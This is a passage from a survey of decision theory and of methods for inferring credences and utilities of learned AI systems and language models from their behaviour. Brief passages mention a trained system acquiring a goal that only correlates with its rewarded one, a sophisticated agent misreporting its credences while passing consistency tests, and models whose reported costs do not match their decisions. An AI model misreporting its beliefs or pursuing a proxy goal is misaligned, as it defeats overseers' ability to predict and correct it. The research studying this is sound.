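Some decision theorists would pay the driver and drink the toxin without relying on an earlier plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anything depends on it. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* explains the idea with a calculator. If you predict that it will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display both depend on the same function, addition. Similarly, the driver's prediction and the hitchhiker's choice both depend on her way of deciding. If her way of deciding leads her to pay, he will have predicted that and saved her. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that such an agent considers what would happen if functional decision theory recommended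 one act or another, rather than what would happen if she chose one or the other.

Updateless decision theory reaches similar verdicts without requiring an actual commitment. An updateless agent does whatever her earlier self would have committed her to doing before she received her present evidence. A hitchhiker who had never thought about deserts would still pay, because committing to pay would have been a good idea.

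Will MacAskill devised the "Bomb" case for his *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* gives a clearer version. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb, which would take you a few hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor put nothing in the left-hand box if it predicted that you would take that box on seeing a bomb there, and otherwise put in a real bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You see a bomb in the left-hand box.

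Suppose burning to death has a utility of −1,000,000,000 and cleaning up has a utility of −1. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box even if it holds a bomb has an expected utility of −1,000,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴, or −10⁻¹⁵. A policy of taking the right-hand box in that case has an expected utility of about −1, because the predictor will almost certainly foresee it and put the bomb in the left-hand box. So under functional decision theory you should take the left-hand box, even though you can now see the bomb in it and taking it will certainly kill you.

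MacAskill holds that when an agent is certain of the outcome of each act, she should choose the one with the highest utility, and functional decision theory breaks this rule. Schwarz called the theory's recommendation "insane". Defenders reply that the policy was an excellent bet, with odds of a trillion trillion to one in its favor, and that losing such a bet doesn't show it was unwise to make.

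A bad result doesn't discredit a good decision, as with the doctor who recommended vaccination. She didn't know which child the vaccine would kill, and no sensible doctor would give it to that child if she knew. In Bomb, however, you know the result of your choice before you make it. The reply therefore works only if a person should judge her act by what she knew before she saw the boxes, which critics of these theories deny.

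Applying each view to an agent who cares only about money, health and survival gives these results:

| | Pay the driver in the city? | Drink the toxin? | Take the box with the bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | No | No | No |
| Bratman's restricted theory | No | No | No |
| Resolute choice | Yes, if she planned to | Yes, if she planned to | Only if she had planned to |
| Functional and updateless decision theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

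The post on commitment proposes that people could act as functional decision theory recommends without accepting it as a theory of rational choice, by making one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit themselves to in advance. A woman who had made this commitment would take the box with the bomb and burn to death, and she could agree with MacAskill that her choice was irrational. She might have the same credences and utilities as a follower of functional decision theory and make the same choices, but she would make them because of her commitment rather than her decision rule.

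But they would have different reasons for getting into this position. Someone who judges acts by their effects has reason to make the commitment only if it will influence what others predict. A commitment made after the predictor had filled the boxes could not have kept the bomb out. The post answers that nobody has yet predicted people closely enough for this to matter, which eases the concern for ordinary life but not for Bomb.

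Utilities could also explain the choice to take the bomb. In the post, the person facing the bomb reaches for the other box but stops, feeling that they could never live with betraying their past self. If that betrayal would be worse for them than burning to death, even a causal decision theorist would tell them to take the bomb.

### Sen on acting against one's preferences

The economist Amartya Sen holds that people act from commitments that go against their own preferences, and that a preference-based theory of choice can't account for such acts. If he is right, the problem arises even in ordinary cases, without predictors or brain scanners. Suppose a man has promised to help a neighbour move house. He values an afternoon at home at 5 and an afternoon of carrying boxes at 2, and nobody would blame him for staying home, but he still goes and carries the boxes.

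The usual reply is that these figures leave out something he cares about. If breaking his promise is worth −4 to him, staying at home is worth only 5 − 4 = 1, and helping has the highest utility. On this reply, a person's preferences include everything that moves him to choose one act over another, so he can hardly act against them deliberately. Sen's claim is more plausible, and more interesting, if a person's preferences cover only what he would like for himself, and a Bayesian can accept the claim in that sense.

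Roy takes Sen and Bratman to support a second ranking of options, separate from the agent's preferences. He constructs one by giving every intended prize a utility of 1 and every other prize 0. In the traveller's second ranking, leaving early is then worth 0.95 and dinner 0.5, while her preferences still rate them at 6 and 8. Roy notes that philosophers disagree about whether decision theory should include commitments in this way, and cites Philip Pettit. Roy himself has argued that a second ranking is unnecessary as long as the theory deals with ideal agents. A second ranking also doesn't determine what the traveller should do when it conflicts with her preferences, so she needs something like a threshold.

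We may predict the man's actions equally well whether we describe his promise as a commitment or as a utility of −4 for breaking it, at least until somebody offers him enough to break it. The choice matters more when we ask whether his actions are justified. If he stops caring about promises, so that breaking one no longer lowers his utility, his utilities will favour staying at home. A Bayesian who goes by them will then say that he should stay, but his neighbour can still hold him to his promise.

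## Can a learned system's credences and utilities be recovered from its behaviour?

Some early AI researchers, influenced partly by Bratman's work, built agents whose code stored beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly, so anyone could look up what such an agent intended. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, point out that agents produced by machine learning contain no such entries. A trained neural network consists of numerical weights, none of them labelled "credence in rain" or "promise to deliver the package". To describe the network in terms of decision theory, an observer has to infer its credences and utilities, usually from its policy, the rule by which it selects an action in each situation.

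### What a representation theorem proves

Savage's representation theorem seems to offer a way to recover a system's credences and utilities from its behaviour. It shows that an agent whose ranking of possible acts meets certain conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, explains that only one probability function then fits the ranking, and that the utilities are fixed except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

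One of the conditions is a form of independence. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit a woman gets. If tails gives her an apple, she would rather get an apple than an orange on heads. Independence requires her to have the same preference about heads if tails gives her an orange. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that without this condition we could not value each possibility separately and then take a weighted average.

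Savage's theorem does not apply well to learned systems. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note that the theorem requires a ranking of all acts, whereas a policy shows only the top-ranked act. They add that most current systems violate the theorem's conditions. Even if a system's behaviour matches some set of credences and utilities, the system need not have learned anything, because an observer may be able to assign credences and utilities to a policy of acting at random. For example, if every outcome has the same utility, any choice maximises expected utility.

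Elliott stresses that being able to describe an agent as having certain credences doesn't show that the agent has them. Savage's uniqueness result holds only for a given decision rule and kind of function. An observer could replace each credence with its square and assume that the agent weights utilities by the square roots of the new numbers. A credence of 0.5 would become 0.25, but every act would have the same value as before. With Jeffrey's theorem, two probability functions can fit the same preferences and differ even on which of two claims is more probable.

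Philosophers whom Elliott calls "preference functionalists" hold that an agent's credences are largely or entirely a matter of its preferences. On this view, a description that makes the best sense of the agent's choices is correct, whatever the system's weights are. Elliott is sympathetic to this view. But if several descriptions fit the choices equally well, the view needs some further way to select one.

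### Is the flood likely, or is money worth more in a flood?

Savage also assumed that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose a program trades contracts on behalf of a farm beside a river. Contract F pays $1,000 if the river floods this year, and contract D pays $1,000 if it does not. The program's trades show that it values F twice as much as D. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0, all three rows of this table fit those trades.

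| | Credence in a flood | Utility of $1,000 in a flood | Credence in no flood | Utility of $1,000 without a flood | Value of F | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Second description | 0.25 | 8 | 0.75 | 4/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Third description | 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Choices depend only on the products of credence and utility. To get from the first row to the second, we halve the credence in a flood and double every utility in that state, then multiply the credence in no flood by 3/2 and every utility in that state by 2/3. This leaves the expected utility of every possible contract unchanged. Savage's assumption would select the third row, because it is the only one in which $1,000 is worth the same in both states. But money may well be worth more when the farm is flooded than when it is dry.

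Watching the program learn does not help either. Suppose it receives a sensor reading that is three times as likely if a flood is coming as if one isn't. If it updates in the usual way, it should now value F six times as much as D on all three descriptions.

The forum post credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that the same preferences can be divided into probabilities and utilities in different ways. One commenter replies that the choice of division is not very interesting, since it does not affect behaviour. That is right if we only want to predict the program's trades. The post's author answers that the choice matters to anyone who wants to correct an agent's beliefs without changing its values. Suppose hydrologists establish that the chance of a flood is 0.3, and an engineer sets the program's credence to that value. With the first row's utilities, F is now worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and D 0.7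 × 2 = 1.4, so the program should prefer D. With the second row's, F is worth 2.4 and D about 0.9, so it should prefer F. The engineer cannot tell from the trades which preference the program would have if only its mistaken credence were corrected.

### Goals and ways of planning

The three descriptions of the program all assume that it maximises expected utility. The ambiguity is much greater if the program might plan badly. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who already knows a person's whole policy and wants to infer what the person values. They divide the policy into a reward function, which corresponds to utilities, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy.

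Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward. For example, a compulsive gambler might love gambling and pursue it efficiently, or hate it and be very bad at avoiding it.

A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. They then describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be:

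- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

The correct pair determines the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into one of the absurd pairs, so the absurd pairs are at most slightly more complex than the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that the correct pair is much more complex than the absurd ones because it has to record the size of each human bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

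One could reasonably object that the three absurd pairs above merely list what the person does, so an observer who had seen only half of the behaviour could not use them to predict the rest. This objection does not apply to another pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann construct by reversing both parts of the correct one. A chess program that aims to lose, and always picks the worst move for that aim, will play exactly like one that aims to win and always picks the best move. The two descriptions also agree about positions nobody has seen, and they are about equally simple. A helper who accepted the wrong description would try to make the program lose.

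An observer who knows that an agent always plans perfectly can learn its reward function, up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, by watching it in enough environments. If the agent's rationality is unknown, no amount of watching is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer also needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a reasonable way to pursue one. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

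Besides observing a trained system's behaviour, engineers know what they rewarded in training and can examine its weights. But Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, point out that a system may have acquired a goal that only correlates with the one its designers rewarded, so knowing the training reward is not enough to identify the system's goal.

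Later researchers have studied which reward functions a given set of behaviour leaves open, and what happens when the observer assumes the wrong planner. Others assume that they know some parts of the problem and infer the rest. Cano Córdoba and colleagues, for example, assume an accurate model of the environment, and ask whether an agent was trying to bring about a particular event. They compare the probability of the event under the agent's policy with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy would give it:

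intention-quotient = (P(agent) − P(lowest)) / (P(highest) − P(lowest))

Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. Just before the collision, the probability of hitting the pedestrian was 0.8 under the most dangerous policy, 0.1 under the safest, and 0.73 under the car's own policy. The quotient is (0.73 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.9, which suggests that the car was steering towards the pedestrian. If the highest and lowest probabilities had been nearly equal, the car could hardly have affected what happened, and the quotient would be weak evidence.

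A car that was driving too fast to save time could also get a high score. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for similar scenarios, such as one in which the pedestrian is visible earlier. If the car brakes there, it probably wasn't aiming at anyone. Even then, the method detects intention only in the sense of a state the agent plans towards, and doesn't show whether the agent would reconsider as Bratman recommends.

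### Recovering a model of the environment

Richens and colleagues use an agent's policy and goals to infer what it must have learned about its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in, the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes, and every state is reachable from every other. An observer can give the agent goals, each of which is a sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

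The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.3. The observer tells it either to go left first and then have the door open at most *k* times in 100 presses, or to go right first and then have the door open more than *k* times. If *k* is 50, a good robot will go left, because more than 50 openings are very unlikely. If *k* is 10, it will go right. The observer tries every value of *k*, finds that the robot switches at about 30, and so recovers the probability of 0.3 without looking inside the robot.

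If *P* is the true probability of some transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the observer can estimate it with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, this is about 0.053 at a depth of 201 and 0.024 at a depth of 1,001. An agent that can achieve long sequences of goals must therefore have learned a lot about the effects of its actions, however its designers trained it.

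The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If *P* = 0.0001, the bound at a depth of 201 is about 0.001, ten times the probability, so an agent can satisfy all the assumptions without having learned that such an event is possible. There is no guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent may need to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

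Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. But the average error of the recovered probabilities was low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate one would expect from the theorem.

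*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random if *δ* is less than 1/2, because at *δ* = 1/2 it could toss a coin between left and right every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is somewhat weaker. In the example with *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and a depth of 201, the bound rises from 0.053 to about 0.079.

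The agent also no longer needs to see which state it is in. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is surprising. This works because the observer's goals still refer to the real states, and wandering at random is one of the best ways to achieve them when there is no hurry. The agent only has to make its first choice well, which requires knowing the probability. Cifuentes thinks the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

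Recovering these probabilities is not enough to recover the agent's credences. The theorem uses the agent's success to show that its policy encodes the environment's true probabilities. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses these probabilities to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also describe a variant that is closer to a representation theorem. If the agent has its own model of the environment and acts almost optimally according to it, the same method recovers that model, even if it is false. This variant requires much less than Savage's conditions do, but it assumes that the agent has a model and that the observer knows the agent's goals.

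### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can predict from an AI system's behaviour when the setting changes. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to a causal model, that the observer can see the utilities it receives, and that the system's credences about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where it was trained, a condition they call "grounding".

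In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A makes 40% of patients healthy and B makes 60% healthy. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure, and B works for all of them, while A works for half. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients on a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to this level. It may seem obvious that the system will choose B.

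But the training data do not settle this. On one causal model that fits all of the data, B would help 80% of patients on the second drug and A would help 20%. On another, B would help 40% and A 80%. The models can differ this much because 60% of patients had a different blood pressure in training, and nobody has seen how they respond to treatment at the new level. B helps all of the other patients, who are 40% of the population, and A helps half of them, or 20% of the population. If all the patients in the unknown group would respond to A and not B, B's advantage (the share of patients B helps minus the share A helps) is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If they would all respond to B and not A, it is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The system's model could put the advantage anywhere between these figures, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

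For cases like this, with a yes-or-no outcome and no further information about the patient, the general rule is that the observer can rule out a decision *d** if and only if there is another decision *d* such that

P(healthy and *z*, given *d*) > P(healthy and *z*, given *d**) + 1 − P(*z*, given *d**)

where *z* is the condition that the new setting imposes on everybody. Suppose 80% of patients had the relevant blood pressure in training, and B again worked for all of them and A for half. Then 0.8 is greater than 0.4 + 0.2, and the observer can be sure that the system will not choose A.

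Bellot and colleagues prove that this rule is exact, meaning that if the inequality fails for every alternative to *d**, some model that fits the data would lead the system to choose *d**. Training the system in several settings narrows the range of decisions left open. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the system's past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

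Relaxing the assumptions widens the range of possible values for B's advantage in the medical case. If the system's credences may be slightly wrong, the lower bound falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a healthy patient, the lower bound is −0.64. If its idea of health might be unrelated to the doctors' measure, the lower bound is −1, and past behaviour provides no information.

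These limits are compatible with the theorem about capable agents. The two causal models agree about the results of each treatment in training, so recovering those probabilities would not distinguish the models. Richens and colleagues mention an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. But an observer who has seen the system treat patients in only one setting does not know whether it is such an agent.

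Past behaviour can also fail to show what a system believes it is doing. Bellot and colleagues say that a system regards a decision as fair if, according to its model, the patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. They prove that any observed behaviour is consistent with a system that regards its decisions as fair. So an observer who can predict every decision in the old setting may still not know whether the system regards its decisions as unfair.

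### A prohibition or a very large disutility?

Suppose a software agent tidies a company's files and never deletes customer records without permission. It might have a fixed prohibition on unauthorised deletion, or it might assign that outcome a very low utility, such as −1,000,000. In its ordinary work, deleting records would gain it at most 100 units of utility, so it would always leave them alone in either case.

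To tell them apart, we have to change the stakes or the probabilities. The table compares three agents. The first refuses any act with some chance of deleting records, the second refuses any act with more than a 1% chance of deleting them, and the third maximises expected utility. Each agent receives the gain whether or not it deletes anything.

| Gain from the act | Chance of deleting records | Prohibition on any risk | Prohibition above 1% | Utility of −1,000,000 |
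|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Certain | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Refuses | Acts | Refuses (100 − 1,000) |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Refuses | Acts | Acts (100 − 10) |
| 30,000 | 1 in 50 | Refuses | Refuses | Acts (30,000 − 20,000) |
| 2,000,000 | Certain | Refuses | Refuses | Acts (2,000,000 − 1,000,000) |

A tester could fix the chance of deletion, raise the gain until the agent acts, and then repeat this for other chances. The first agent never acts. The second acts for any gain when the chance is 1% or less, and for no gain when it is higher. The third requires a gain equal to the chance multiplied by 1,000,000, which is 10,000 at a 1% chance and 1,000 at a 0.1% chance.

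The difference also affects what would justify a deletion. In the last row, the customers can complain if either agent deletes the records. The third agent's utilities favour deleting them, but the second agent would break its own rule by doing so.

Refusals alone can't establish a prohibition. An agent that refuses a gain of 2,000,000 might have a utility of −10,000,000 for deleting records, and a tester who raises the offer can only rule out larger and larger finite figures. A single deletion is stronger evidence that there is no prohibition, but it might be a planning error rather than a choice that reflects the agent's utilities. A prohibition on any risk of deletion would also rule out almost everything an agent does to a file system, since almost any action there has some tiny chance of deleting the wrong file. An agent that seems to have such a prohibition may be leaving remote possibilities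 out of its decision table, and will then act until somebody points out the risk.

The tester may also not know the agent's credences. Suppose the tester says that the chance of deletion is 1 in 100,000, and the agent refuses a gain of 100. Its utility for deletion might be below −10,000,000. Or it might be −1,000,000, with a credence in deletion above 1 in 10,000, because the agent doesn't trust the tester's figure. As with the flood contracts, the choice depends only on the product of credence and utility. Either-or goals could in principle reveal the credence separately, since the agent's choice depends on which of two things it thinks is more likely and not on what it would give up to avoid them. But the guarantee is weakest for rare events. With *δ* = 0.1, the bound of Richens and colleagues guarantees an estimate within a tenth of a probability of 0.0001 only if the agent is competent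 at goals with about 2.2 million steps.

The agent may also doubt the gain. If it is certain that the records are real but only 1% confident that it will receive the promised 2,000,000, its expected gain is 20,000. If it assigns deletion a utility of −1,000,000, it will refuse, just as an agent with a prohibition would.

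## Do language models act on the probabilities and commitments they state?

An observer could see only the trades that the farm's trading program made, but can ask a language model how probable a flood is. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to continue text and then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. If such a model acted on the probability it gave, the observer would know its credence and could work out its utilities from its choices. But the stated probability is itself an output, and training could produce a model that gives sensible probabilities and makes sensible decisions when asked for each, without the probabilities influencing the decisions.

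Different ways of asking a model for its probabilities can also give different results. Researchers can have the model write out a number, ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability that the network gives to "yes" as its next word, or repeat a question many times and count the answers. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the model Qwen3.8-27B about 480 claims and their negations. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from the next word. By the second method, the model rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. Jev, a system that outputs probabilities instead of text, had a smaller average error, 0.064. But when the researchers asked Jev about three labels of which exactly one had to apply,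 its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

### Updating and betting

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They showed a model some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and obtained its probability that the patient was diabetic. Then they revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely those remaining measurements would be for a diabetic and for a non-diabetic, so that they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been.

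The average squared difference between the calculated probability and the one the model gave was 0.06 for Llama and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. A squared difference of 0.06 corresponds to a gap of about 0.24, and 0.25 to a gap of 0.5. For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability was also less accurate about the true diagnosis than the first, although the model had more information by then.

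In another experiment, the models gave probabilities for open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on the answers at the market's odds. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 55 cents. Buying the contract has an expected profit of 15 cents, so the model should bet on the event. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more often than not. When the goal was to maximise the expected logarithm of money, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing.

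Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so bad arithmetic alone doesn't explain their errors. The models might have been deferring to the market, which Pal and colleagues told them was fair. Deference could explain small or haphazard bets, but not a tendency to bet against one's own probability. A forecaster who says 0.7 and then learns that the market price is 0.55 might sensibly lower her figure. If she lowers it only part of the way, she should still buy the contract. If she lowers it all the way to 0.55, she has no reason to prefer either side. The bets also weren't haphazard, since the side a model chose when maximising money correlated at about 85–90% with the side it chose when maximising the logarithm of money. Something fairly stable determined the bets, but an observer who relied on the stated probabilities would have predicted many of them wrongly.

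### What a stated probability leaves out

Pal and colleagues could call a bet wrong because they had told the models what to maximise. Yamin, Tang and colleagues devised two tests that work whatever the model's utilities are (*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, 2026). They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

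The first test is whether a model's decision contains information about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a condition, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses 20 patients, of whom 12 (60%) have the condition, compared with 18 (22.5%) of the other 80. Its decisions therefore distinguished between patients with the same stated probability. If the model had acted on a credence of 0.3 in all 100 cases, this difference could have arisen only by luck.

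The second test is whether the model's choices shift towards acts that are better if the patient is ill as its stated probability of illness rises. Both tests allow for some randomness in the choices. If a model passes both, its decisions could have come from a nearly rational agent who had the stated credences. This would not prove that the model had them, since a sophisticated enough agent could misreport its credences and still pass.

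Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout, using cases of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first test, but by very different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5% or 6% for the other three. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed, and six were inconclusive. The stated probabilities were therefore incomplete summaries of what the models acted on, though fairly good ones for the stronger models. Models that did well on these tests could still state probabilities that were inconsistent with one another.

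### Inferring a decision threshold from choices

Suppose a model has to decide whether to test patients for kidney disease, and a user says that missing a case is four times as bad as testing a healthy person. If the probability of disease is *p*, testing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and not testing has an expected cost of 4*p*. Testing is better when 1 − *p* is less than 4*p*, which means when *p* is above 1/5. More generally, if a missed case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is

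t = 1 / (r + 1)

A user could set the same threshold by offering a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not, since 4*p* − (1 − *p*) is positive when *p* is above 1/5. Or the user could tell the model to test anyone whose probability of illness is above 20%. An agent that maximises expected points would make the same decisions under all three instructions.

To find the threshold the model actually uses, an observer presents it with many patients and records how often it recommends a test at each credence. The results might look like this:

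| Credence that the patient is ill | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients the model tests | 6% | 25% | 50% | 71% | 85% |

The threshold is the credence at which the model is as likely to test as not, which here is 0.3. With less tidy data, the observer can fit a curve of the form

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β × ln(c / (1 − c))

where *c* is the credence and *s* the share tested. The figures in the table fit α = 1.7 and β = 2. The share is one half when the right-hand side is 0, so ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) is then −1.7/2 = −0.85, which gives a credence of 0.30. A larger β would mean that the model switched more sharply from not testing to testing. A threshold of 0.3 suits somebody who thinks a missed case is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. This model is therefore not following the user, who said four times.

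In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this method on nine models in three subjects: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game where players hide their roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases in each subject, a model answered three questions about probability and made 13 decisions, including matched sets with the three kinds of instruction. They inferred a single number for the model's credence in each case from several answers, rather than relying on any one, and tested how well it predicted the others.

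For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were still accurate for subjects and kinds of instruction that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the curves. For the best models, one plainly stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the number inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

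The thresholds followed a similar pattern. In weaker models, they depended on how the user worded the instruction, and were often higher when the decision was framed as a bet. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, they were close to the instructed thresholds and hardly changed with the wording. They point out that a higher threshold for bets isn't necessarily irrational, because it could reflect risk aversion. But a weak model might test a patient when the user mentions costs and not test the same patient when the user mentions points. An observer who had measured both thresholds could predict this, but a doctor who wanted the same policy both times wouldn't get it.

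These results are hard to compare directly with those of Pal and colleagues, who tested older models and required them to choose the size of a bet as well as the side. Smolin and Wilder also used a different standard. They let each model have whatever thresholds best fitted its decisions, so a model could be predictable without acting as its stated probability required. Wilder remarks in *do llms have beliefs* that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalise any behaviour, which is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about rewards and planners. He and Smolin guard against this by allowing only one number per case and requiring the chance of each decision to rise with it. A model that passed under those restrictions on unfamiliar subjects is at least behaving as an agent with credences would.

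### Bad beliefs or bad decisions?

A model may make a mistake because its probability is wrong or because it fails to act properly on a correct one. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by giving the model the utilities and enough data to determine the correct probability. Each prompt lists past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then describes a new case. The model gives the probability of a positive outcome and, in a separate conversation, labels the case positive or negative under stated costs.

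Suppose the correct probability of a positive case is 0.3, a false alarm has a loss of 2 and a miss has a loss of 8. The expected loss is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for the positive label and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for the negative label, so the positive label is better by 1. The positive label is better whenever the probability is above 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2, so a model that states a probability of 0.15 should choose the negative label. The belief loss is the extra expected loss from acting on the stated probability instead of the correct one. The decision loss is the extra expected loss from the model's actual choice compared with acting on its stated probability.

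| Stated probability | Label chosen | Belief loss | Decision loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | Negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | Positive | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model made the right choice although its stated probability favoured the wrong one. This might be luck, or the model might have based its choice on something better than the probability it stated.

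In simple cases with at most one feature, GPT-5.5 made no mistakes of either kind when it could reason before answering, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro. With more features, these models had some decision losses, mostly because their probabilities were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large decision losses even in the simple cases. Sun and colleagues then gave it the probability, so that it only had to choose the better label. It did this reliably with reasoning, but without reasoning it chose the label that the probability implied only 87% to 90% of the time.

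Sun and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on problems of this kind and on weather warnings and clinical notes. Rewarding it for accurate probabilities made them more accurate, but its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding it for good decisions improved its decisions and barely changed its probabilities. They suggest that the model had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision. If so, a forecaster who asked such a model why it had issued a hail warning might be given a probability that played no part in the warning.

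### Whose costs does a model use?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), who also ran the two medical tests, tried to recover models' utilities in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using the same four models and medical conditions. They took each model's stated probability as its credence and estimated the disutilities of a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions. They could recover only the ratios between these disutilities, since doubling all of them would change nothing. Adding noise to the stated probabilities hardly changed the estimates.

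Then they asked each model what costs it was using. The table shows how often each model's decision minimised expected cost, given its stated probability and three estimates of its costs. The last column is for decisions made with the model's own stated probability in the prompt.

| | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its stated probability in the prompt |
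|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. Even so, the reported costs were poor predictors of the decisions, and they usually exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm.

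The last column shows that a probability affects a model's decisions differently when it is written in the prompt. The decisions became more orderly, but the inferred costs also changed, with the models acting as if deferring had a higher cost. This poses a problem for the engineer who wanted to correct the trading program's credence in a flood without changing its values. When Yamin and colleagues supplied correct probabilities and assumed that the costs would stay the same, their predictions of how much the decisions would improve had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When they allowed for the change in costs, the correlation was 0.75.

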